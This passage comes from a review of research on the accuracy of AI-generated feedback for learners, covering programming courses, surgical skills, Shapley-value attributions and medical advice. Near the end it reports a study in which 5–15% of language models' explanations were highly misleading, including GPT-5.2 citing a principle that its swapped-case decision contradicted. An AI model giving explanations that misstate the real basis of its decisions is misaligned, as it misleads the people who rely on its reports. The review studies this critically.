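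The researchers compared the tool with a simpler version in which instructors described their rules in ordinary language. Sixteen instructors used both versions and had ten minutes in each to review up to 35 messages. In a sample of the messages they approved, the feedback met 91% of the instructors' own rules with the tool and 57% with the simpler version. The researchers also asked the instructors to fix faulty rules. The repaired rules were right on 77% of the test cases with the tool and 32% with the simpler version.

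Using the simpler version, one instructor wrote five rules, never went back to them and kept accepting the software's revisions even when they broke most of those rules. With the tool, the same instructor made small corrections by hand and watched for messages that didn't fit. On average, instructors changed or added rules 2.75 times with the tool and 0.44 times without it.

The 91% figure measures how well messages follow the instructor's rules, not whether they are accurate. If the only rules are to be brief and not to reveal the solution, a short message that describes the wrong bug will score 100%. In a separate test with 240 cases, the tool identified only 69% of the messages that a rule should have changed. A method that used plain-language descriptions identified 99%, but it also flagged many more messages that needed no change. The comparison slightly favors the plain-language method,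 because the researchers gave it the annotators' own statements of what they meant, while the tool had to infer this from edits. A method that misses 1% and raises false alarms may still be better for keeping false claims away from students, if someone has time to check the alarms.

A training programme could test its own reviewers by mixing a few known errors into the messages they check, then removing any they approve before learners see them. Real errors that people had found earlier in the system's output would work best, as they do for testing a software checker. The programme would then know roughly how reliable a human approval is.

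### Invalid test cases in a programming course

Heickal and Lan (2026), in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, studied a Python course in which nobody reviewed the AI feedback before students saw it. Their dataset, ProgFeed, contains 6,693 submissions by 215 students from autumn 2025. When a student's program failed, the system randomly gave one of three responses: a short hint in words, a test case meant to expose the fault, or no AI feedback. GPT-4o mini wrote the hints and test cases. All students could see which of the instructor's tests they had passed.

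A test case consists of an input and the output a correct program should give. Heickal and Lan ran the AI-written test cases on the student's program and a correct reference program.

| Result | Share of test cases | What the student received |
|---|---|---|
| Student's program fails, reference program passes | 66% | A real example of the fault |
| Both programs fail | 24% | An example with the wrong expected output |
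| No difference exposed | 10% | An example that doesn't reveal the fault |

The case in the middle row is the most harmful. Suppose an exercise asks for the largest number in a list, and the AI-written test gives 4 as the correct answer for 3, 9 and 4. A student who trusts the test may spend an hour trying to make the program give a wrong answer.

Submissions that received valid test cases had the highest average pass rates, and those that received the other two kinds had much lower rates. This doesn't prove that invalid tests lowered the pass rates. Valid tests may be easier for a language model to write when a program is nearly right, and students with such programs would do better anyway. Valid test cases didn't reduce the number of further attempts. Heickal and Lan suggest that beginners lack the debugging skills to use an example, even a correct one.

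Students who received hints were significantly more likely to eventually solve the problem than students with no AI feedback, with odds 2.33 times as high. Students who received test cases were not significantly more likely to solve it. Heickal and Lan describe the hint result as being more than twice as likely to succeed, but doubling the odds does not double the probability. If 80% of students would succeed without hints, multiplying the odds by 2.33 would raise that to about 90%. Heickal and Lan also caution that the results show only associations, because the system gave feedback only after a failure. On the next attempt, 34.5% of programs improved after a hint, compared with 31.4% after no AI feedback, and the difference was not significant.

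The course could have avoided most of the problem with test cases. Checking whether a test case is valid takes two program runs and no human judgement, and the instructor already had the reference program. Running both programs before students saw the test cases would have caught the 34% that were invalid, and those students could have received a hint instead.

The hints look much more reliable. GPT-4.1, rather than students, labelled a sample of 442 and rated 92.5% helpful, 5.4% vague and 2.0% incorrect. Heickal and Lan report no human check of these labels. The labels may also be biased towards the hints, because OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the model that wrote them. The 66% is much stronger evidence than the 92.5% because it comes from running programs.

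### Twelve medical students learning to suture

There is very little evidence on whether feedback based on explainable AI improves physical skills. *Explainable AI for Automated User-specific Feedback in Surgical Skill Acquisition* (Gomez, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small randomised study in which 12 medical students closed wounds on a practice board. Software estimated the angle of each hand and the gap between thumb and index finger during each part of the task, then compared these estimates with averages from five experts.

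Six students saw their three largest differences from the experts. Each difference came with a short expert clip and a sentence on whether the student's measurement was higher or lower. The other six students watched an expert place a complete suture. The sentences came from a fixed template, not a language model, so any error would have come from the measurements, for example if the software had mislabeled one part of the task as another.

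After the feedback, the students who saw the explanations moved closer to the experts on average, and the others moved further away. But individual results varied so much that the difference was not significant (p = 0.25). The groups also didn't differ significantly in mental workload, confidence or how useful they found the feedback.

With only six students in each group, the study was unlikely to detect any effect that wasn't very large. It would have needed about 32 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one observed. Neither the null result nor the favourable trend therefore establishes whether the explanations helped.

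Across all 12 students, reported workload fell significantly between the two sessions, while confidence and self-rated instrument handling rose significantly. Average confidence increased from 3.6 to 4.9 out of 10. The increase was similar in both groups, even though one group's hand positions had, on average, moved away from those of the experts. Feeling more capable after feedback is evidently a poor guide to whether the feedback changed anything.

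### What a "helpful" rating measures

Developers often report that learners like AI feedback. In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2025), college students training as tutors could ask GPT-3.5 for comments on their answers. Of the 332 ratings they gave, 94% were "helpful" and 1.8% were "incorrect". Yet after the researchers adjusted for the kind of learner who asks for comments, they found significant learning gains in only two of the seven lessons. *WIP* (2025), a short paper on an AI tutor for circuit analysis, reports similar reactions. Of 66 responses, 91% called the feedback helpful and one reported an error. Another student said the tutor had marked an answer wrong even though it matched the tutor's own solution, but the researchers counted this under "other".

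Neither team reports how many messages were wrong, so the share of errors that learners noticed is unknown. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* reports errors in 7% of 2,389 pieces of feedback on a statistics exam, using a broad definition that included anything confusing or misleading. That was a different system, but the result suggests that learners who report errors 1% or 2% of the time may be missing some.

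High average ratings would be weak evidence of accuracy even if learners were good judges. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 messages contain an error and that learners call 94% of the sound ones helpful. The overall rating will be 94% if they rate the faulty messages the same way, and 87% if they reject every faulty one. A developer who sees a rating of about 90% can't tell which case is closer to the truth without knowing which messages were wrong.

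Studies of preferences have the same gap. In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, Deriyeva and Paassen (2025) found that 12 university teachers preferred a language model's explanations of a student's progress to those written by human teachers. The difference was large, at 1.34 standard deviations for explanations of the student's skills and 0.95 for advice on what to do next. But the students were invented, no learners rated the explanations, and the study didn't measure accuracy. Deriyeva and Paassen suggest that the language model's texts did well because they were longer and more detailed. If so, the teachers preferred explanations that had more chances to be wrong. The teachers in Borchers and colleagues' study tended to cut such length and detail before sending feedback to real students.

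In *iLLuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024), 114 students preferred language-model explanations of a predicted course result to standard charts and text 89.5% of the time. The researchers recruited the students online and told them that the explanations described their own work in courses they were taking, but the data came from other people. Because the students had no memory of the work to check the explanations against, their preferences could depend on how clear or useful the explanations seemed but not on whether they were true.

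Learners don't accept all feedback, however. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) cites a study in which students received comments on their academic writing without knowing whether an AI or an instructor had written them. They rejected more than 40% of the AI comments and fewer than 20% of the instructors'. Some of the rejected comments may have been wrong and others merely unhelpful, but the students noticed a difference in quality between the two sources. Feedback on writing may be easier to judge than feedback on suctioning, because students can reread their own paragraph while they consider the comment.

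Noticing that something is poor also doesn't guarantee a better decision. In the study of rare blood diseases, physicians were much more likely to give the language model a neutral or negative rating when its answer was biased, but their own answers did not improve. A study of learners therefore needs to measure separately whether they rate a false message lower and whether they avoid acting on it.

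Heickal and Lan's ProgFeed data include programs, test cases and weekly surveys of how useful students found the feedback. Other researchers could use the surveys to see whether ratings fell in weeks when students received more invalid test cases. They could also check a student's next submission to see whether the student had changed correct code to satisfy a wrong test.

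## What agreement with the evidence does not establish

A message can match the video and the attributions, and satisfy an instructor, but still mislead the learner. In the simplest case, the upstream model is wrong and the language model accurately describes that model's reasoning.

### A faithful account of a wrong model

In August 2026, Pan, Meng and Suk measured this problem in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*. Their system advises students on whether to take an advanced mathematics course. An upstream model estimates how much the course would raise a student's chance of attending a four-year college, and other software divides the estimate into contributions from the student's characteristics. A large language model turned about 7,000 of these breakdowns into prose. The researchers then trained a much smaller language model on the results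 to produce the estimate, the explanation and the recommendation from the student's characteristics alone.

The researchers audited the explanations in four layers. The first mainly checks that the baseline, the contributions and the residual add up to the estimate. The residual is the part of the estimate that the listed contributions don't account for. SHAP values leave no residual, which is one reason the researchers used a different method. The first layer also checks that the text gives the value and contribution of each feature it cites, and includes no numbers from anywhere else. The second layer tests whether the cited features matter. The third compares the recommendation with the correct one, and the fourth counts recommendations that would do harm.

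The table shows the breakdown for one student, with each contribution as a change in probability.

| Line | Student's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (average effect of the course) | – | +0.2289 |
| Type of school | Catholic or other private | −0.0463 |
| Mathematics achievement | Above average | −0.0409 |
| Socioeconomic status | Below average | +0.0382 |
| Educational expectation | Bachelor's degree | +0.0306 |
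| Mathematics achievement and school climate together | – | −0.0156 |
| Residual | – | +0.0201 |
| Estimated effect | – | +0.2150 |

This breakdown passes because its lines add up, but a poor breakdown would pass too, since the residual is whatever the other lines leave over. The residual here is larger than the contribution just above it, but the prose explanation mentions that contribution and not the residual. Across all the students, the contributions left about a quarter of the variance in the estimates unexplained. A developer could set a limit on the residual or include a note in the text when it is large.

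Nobody can observe how the same student would have done both with and without the course, so the researchers also created artificial data in which they knew the right answers. In these data, three of 21 characteristics changed how much a person gained from a treatment. The researchers trained one version of the small model on the true effects and another on a realistic upstream model's estimates. They tested both versions in a severely imbalanced case, where 97% of people should receive the treatment, and in a moderately imbalanced one, where 72.5% should.

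| Result | Severe imbalance, perfect signal | Severe imbalance, realistic model | Moderate imbalance, perfect signal | Moderate imbalance, realistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that passed the grounding audit | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Cited factors that were spurious | 0% | 26.3% | 0% | 26.3% |
| Correct recommendations | 98.2% | 97.1% | 94.2% | 82.4% |
| People the treatment would harm who were told to take it | 28.9% | 100% | 2.8% | 36.5% |

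Pan and colleagues' "grounding audit" compares the text with a breakdown that the small model writes itself, so the first row didn't change when the upstream signal got worse. Most of the spurious factors came from upstream, where the rate was already about 25%. The 26% figure is rough because it varied widely across the five simulated datasets.

In the severely imbalanced case, the realistic upstream model recommended the treatment to 93% of the people it would harm, and the small model recommended it to all of them. Better upstream estimates would remove much of this problem but not all of it, because the small model still recommended the treatment to 29% of these people after learning from the true effects.

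The failure does not show in the overall accuracy. A system that recommended the treatment to everyone would score the 97.1% in the second column. Similarly, if 97 of 100 trainees are ready to suction patients unsupervised, a system that tells all 100 they are ready will be right 97% of the time but wrong about all three who aren't. Developers should report the error rate for trainees who are not ready separately.

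In a test on real American students, 98.8% of the explanations passed the audit. The upstream model advised 34 of 1,834 students against the course, while the small model recommended it to everyone. Nobody knows whether the advice to those 34 was right, so the researchers could compare the small model's recommendations only with the upstream model's. A training programme can do better by having examiners independently judge a sample of performances, as long as the sample includes enough failures.

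### Attributions that might come out differently

The credit system in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, by Pratama and Tseng, produced the text that reversed three signs for one loan applicant. A single case from a small language model can't establish an error rate, and the comparisons of five models described earlier are much better evidence of error rates. The paper's evidence about the attributions themselves is more useful.

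Pratama and Tseng calculated attributions with SHAP and LIME. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but only one of their top three. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. The rank correlation across the eight shared features was 0.43, which could easily have arisen by chance with so few features.

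The result of a check for rank errors therefore depends on the method that produced the table. The claim "Owning your home mattered most" might pass against a LIME table and fail against a SHAP table for the same applicant. The researchers averaged the two sets of scores but acknowledge that the resulting order isn't a consensus of the two methods. They suggest combining the lists of features without relying on the order. Feedback to a learner could then name the two or three features that both methods identify, without saying which mattered most.

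The finding about income is harder to interpret. Income raised the predicted risk for about half of the 100 applicants and lowered it for the rest, with the more common sign appearing in 53% of cases. Pratama and Tseng call the sign unstable, but accept that some of the variation reflects real interaction. For example, income might raise the risk when the loan is large and lower it otherwise.

An even split can arise without any interaction. Suppose a model lowers the predicted risk by one percentage point for every extra $1,000 of income, and the average income is $60,000. Income then gets an attribution of −10 points for someone earning $70,000 and +10 points for someone earning $50,000. If half the applicants earn more than the average, the signs will split evenly, although the model treats income the same way for every applicant.

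The 53% is therefore weak evidence of instability. A better test would repeat the calculation for the same applicant with a different random seed or reference group, or after retraining the model, and see whether the sign changed. If the differences between cases are real, the feedback only has to use the right sign for each person, but if the signs are unstable, feedback that passes the check might contradict the result of another run.

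The paper has stronger evidence that the upstream model itself is unstable. Changing the inputs by about 1% moved the predicted probability of default by 7.8 percentage points on average and 33 in the worst case. If a model that scores movement were this sensitive, small errors in pose estimation could change both the score and the explanation.

Retraining can also change the ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a credit model that researchers retrained 20 times with different random seeds. SHAP ranked income first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio first the other half. The paper proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking for a single model can at once match that model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. Developers can keep a ranking that may change, or average over several models and allow ties.

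Measurements of one body are often correlated. For example, the wrist usually rises with the elbow. A student who repeats a performance exactly after a software update might therefore hear about the elbow instead of the wrist. Grouping the two as "arm position" would make the feedback more consistent and probably lose little that the student needs.

Correlated features can also hide the reason that a person would consider most important. In Pratama and Tseng's model, a previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 features because the lender's own grade for the loan already reflected it. A faithful explanation would mention the grade and omit the default. A movement score could have the same problem if a general measure of smoothness already reflected one long pause, because the student would hear about smoothness but not the pause.

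### What a Shapley value can't tell a learner

Even a stable SHAP value may not show a learner what to change. Suppose an upstream model uses only hand height and predicts a higher risk of failing when the hand is too low or too high. The average risk is 0.30. One student's hand is at 10 cm and another's is at 45 cm, and the model gives both a risk of 0.50. With only one feature, the SHAP value is the output minus the average, so both students get +0.20. "Your hand height counted against you" is faithful to the model in both cases, but the first student should raise the hand and the second should lower it. Scores for unusualness, such as the suctioning study's, can easily have the same problem because a hand can be unusual in either direction.

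*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about attribution methods with two properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, and if a model is a sum of separate feature effects, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties.

For any attribution, the researchers can construct two models that give it to the same feature, even though increasing the feature raises one model's output and lowers the other's. This holds for classes of models that are at least moderately flexible, such as neural networks. Someone who sees only the attribution can't be sure of doing better than chance at telling which model produced it. If a rule for reading attributions has at least an 80% chance of recognising each model whose output rises, it can't guarantee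 more than a 20% chance of recognising each model whose output falls.

Such worst cases might be rare in practice, but the researchers also found the problem in less contrived ones. In a family of simple one-feature curves, the attribution's sign disagreed with the curve's direction at least a quarter of the time. In experiments with neural networks trained on real data, SHAP was close to random guessing at showing whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output.

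Another objection is that Shapley values can give the most credit to an irrelevant feature. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one of the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other features are. In their example of a decision tree with four features, three together guarantee the prediction, but the fourth, which is irrelevant, gets the largest Shapley value.

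A smaller, contrived model shows how this can happen. It predicts the risk of failing a test of chest compressions from two features.

| | Correct rate | Wrong rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arms straight | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Arms bent | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A trainee has straight arms and a correct rate, so the risk is 0.20. At that rate, the risk would be the same with bent arms. If all four combinations of arm position and rate are equally common, the average risk is 0.30. Learning first that the arms are straight lowers the expected risk to 0.10, and then learning the rate raises it to 0.20. In the opposite order, the rate lowers it to 0.20 and the arms change nothing. The SHAP values are therefore −0.10 for the arms and 0 for the rate. A message faithful to these values would be "Your straight arms helped you, and your rate made no difference", even though changing the rate would change this trainee's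 risk and bending the arms would not.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes cases where a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in yes-or-no models with any number of features.

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it measures a feature's average contribution and isn't meant to show which features guarantee a result. *The Attribution Impossibility* also states that its theorem isn't a criticism of SHAP, which correctly computes each model's Shapley values. The proofs show that misleading cases exist but not how common they are, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves that question for future research. Marques-Silva and Huang's definition also has a weakness, which is that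 a feature can count as relevant because of a combination of values that no real person would produce.

These replies justify a sentence such as "this raised your score compared with the average trainee", but not "change this and you will pass". Many learners will take "this counted most against you" to mean the second.

To check advice, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature it concerns and running the model again. In their experiments, they found the right answers by making 20 copies of each case, with one feature moved up or down by as much as 10% of its range. A feedback system could do the same before telling a student to raise a hand, since most upstream models take little compute to run. The developer would have to change related measurements together, because a wrist that rises 10 cm while the elbow stays still may be an impossible posture. This test would show whether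 following the advice improves the score the model gives, but not whether it improves the student's technique.

### Training a model to highlight what experts highlight

If attributions are unreliable, a developer might check them against the reasons experts give. Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) tried this in *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, before language models wrote much feedback. The model they studied classified short video clips of surgeons stitching during robot-assisted prostate operations as high or low skill, and gave more weight to some frames than others. Two trained raters separately marked the moments that justified a low rating.

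The researchers used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well the frames the model highlighted matched those the raters marked. Precision is the share of highlighted frames that the raters had also marked, and recall is the share of the raters' frames that the model highlighted. The score summarises precision across stricter and looser settings for highlighting. The raters marked about 30% of a typical clip, so random highlighting would score about 0.30.

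The researchers then used the raters' markings to train the model, with data from only the Los Angeles hospital. They also added a component that directly predicted which frames the raters would mark. The table shows the results for needle handling.

| Hospital | Model's own weights, original | Model's own weights, after training | Added component |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Southern California, Los Angeles | 0.488 | 0.595 | 0.677 |
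| St. Antonius Hospital, Gronau, Germany | 0.629 | 0.687 | 0.724 |
| Houston Methodist Hospital | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.697 |

At all three hospitals, the original model did better than chance and the training helped. For needle driving, where the surgeon pushes the needle through tissue, the original match in Los Angeles was only 0.428, and training didn't noticeably improve it.

The last column doesn't show whether the skill rating depended on the highlighted frames. The added component learned to predict the raters' choices, so it could highlight the right frames even if the skill rating depended on others. The skill ratings give little reason to connect the two. For needle handling, the highlights improved a lot but the accuracy of the ratings barely changed. For needle driving, the ratings became more accurate at all three hospitals but the highlights didn't improve. Removing the highlighted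 frames and checking whether the rating changed would test the connection directly.

The match also varied between groups. In Los Angeles, the original highlights matched the raters better for operations on smaller prostates (0.54 against 0.47), while in Houston they matched better for larger ones. Among medical students practising on a model, the match was worse for men. Training reduced these gaps for needle handling but was less effective for needle driving.

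Kiyasseh and colleagues point out that requiring a model to match human explanations could prevent it from identifying better or worse techniques that experts haven't noticed. They also hadn't tested whether surgeons learned faster from the highlights.

### When a difference is not a fault

The surgical raters had written criteria. For example, they rated needle handling as low skill if the surgeon grasped the needle three or more times. The suctioning study's Isolation Forest had no such criteria and measured only how much a student differed from ten nurses.

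Harmless differences are very common when the group of experts is small. If an eleventh nurse is just as skilled as the ten experts, each of the 11 is equally likely to have the highest value on a given measurement, and equally likely to have the lowest. The eleventh nurse therefore has a 2 in 11 chance, or 18%, of falling outside the experts' range. Over 20 measurements, this will happen between three and four times on average. A language model could describe each of these differences confidently and accurately.

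The model can also miss a real fault. If all ten nurses it learned from touch the bed rail after putting on sterile gloves, a student who does the same will look normal. Checking the feedback against the video and the SHAP values won't reveal the fault, because the model never learned to treat it as one.

Developers can estimate how often the first kind of error occurs by running the system on competent nurses whose recordings it hasn't seen and counting the faults it reports. For the second kind, they need a procedure checklist that doesn't depend on what the recorded nurses did. Until developers have confirmed a message against that checklist, "your hand was lower than the nurses' hands" is safer than "your hand was too low".

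### Sound observations, unsafe advice

A correct diagnosis can still lead to a harmful recommendation. In *ChatGPT delivers mostly satisfactory but occasionally inaccurate and potentially unsafe answers*, Banke, Fickert and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 15 questions that surgeons often ask while learning hip arthroscopy, a keyhole operation on the hip joint. Eight experienced surgeons rated each answer, judging two excellent, nine satisfactory with minimal clarification, three satisfactory with moderate clarification and one unsatisfactory.

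The unsatisfactory answer was about how to position the patient. GPT-4o called lying on the side the "gold standard for learners" and suggested a "beach-chair" position. The surgeons considered both statements incorrect and potentially misleading. All eight gave this answer the worst rating, and it was the only answer they all rated the same.

The study tested an older model's answers to questions, not feedback on a performance. But the same advice could follow a true observation. Suppose a trainee places the patient on their back and receives the message "You positioned the patient on their back. Lying on the side is the gold standard for learners." The recording supports the first sentence, but the second could lead the trainee to position the next patient wrongly.

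An overall quality rating can also miss a danger. The surgeons rated the answer on preventing blood clots as satisfactory with minimal clarification, even though it raised safety concerns. Reviewers should therefore judge separately whether following the advice could hurt someone. Important advice needs more than one reviewer, because a single surgeon's rating in this study was only moderately reliable (0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.92 for the average of all eight.

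Developers can also limit the advice the language model can give. Pan and colleagues generated a short list of phrases from their upstream model, such as "lower mathematics achievement is associated with larger benefits", and allowed no other interpretation of the numbers. Instructors on a training programme could write a similar list of approved corrections for each fault, and the language model would choose from it and adapt the wording. This would prevent the model from inventing a new way to position a patient, although it could still choose the wrong correction.

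### When the language model gives the score

In some feedback systems, the same language model grades the work and explains the grade, so a developer has no separate model's attribution table to compare with the explanation. The explanation may still be useful if it helps someone predict how the model would grade similar work.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this kind of prediction with 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Five other language models then predicted its decision on a similar case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

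$$\text{normalized gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises prediction accuracy from 80% to 86%, it has added 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. The 18 models' explanations achieved between 11% and 37% of the possible gain, so they contained information about the models' behaviour but left most of the prediction errors uncorrected.

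A plausible reason from another model was nearly as useful as the model's own, so some of the information wasn't special knowledge the model had about itself. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. For the best GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for the other families it fell by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points.

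Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the vehicle continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

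An earlier study's results seem less encouraging. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small open models make financial predictions, such as whether a company would go bankrupt. They also asked the models whether each feature would have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The answers agreed with the models' SHAP values for 25% to 57% of features, depending on the model and the prompt. Guessing would give about 33% agreement.

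The two results don't necessarily conflict. AlMarri and colleagues asked the models about each feature without showing them a particular case, so the answers were expectations rather than explanations of a decision. The models were also small and only slightly better than chance at some of the predictions. The researchers suggest that words in the feature names, such as "profit", shaped the answers. A grading model could make the same mistake by listing "clear structure" as important to its marks because graders usually value it, even if the marks depend mainly on length.

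Neither study tested graders, and Mayne and colleagues warn that an average gain guarantees nothing about any one explanation. Teachers can test a particular reason themselves. If the feedback says that a report lost marks because it didn't mention the patient's allergies, they can add a sentence about the allergies and have the model grade the report again. They should also try adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead, and have the model grade each version several times, since language models can give different answers to the same question. If both additions raise the mark equally, the missing allergies probably weren't the reason.
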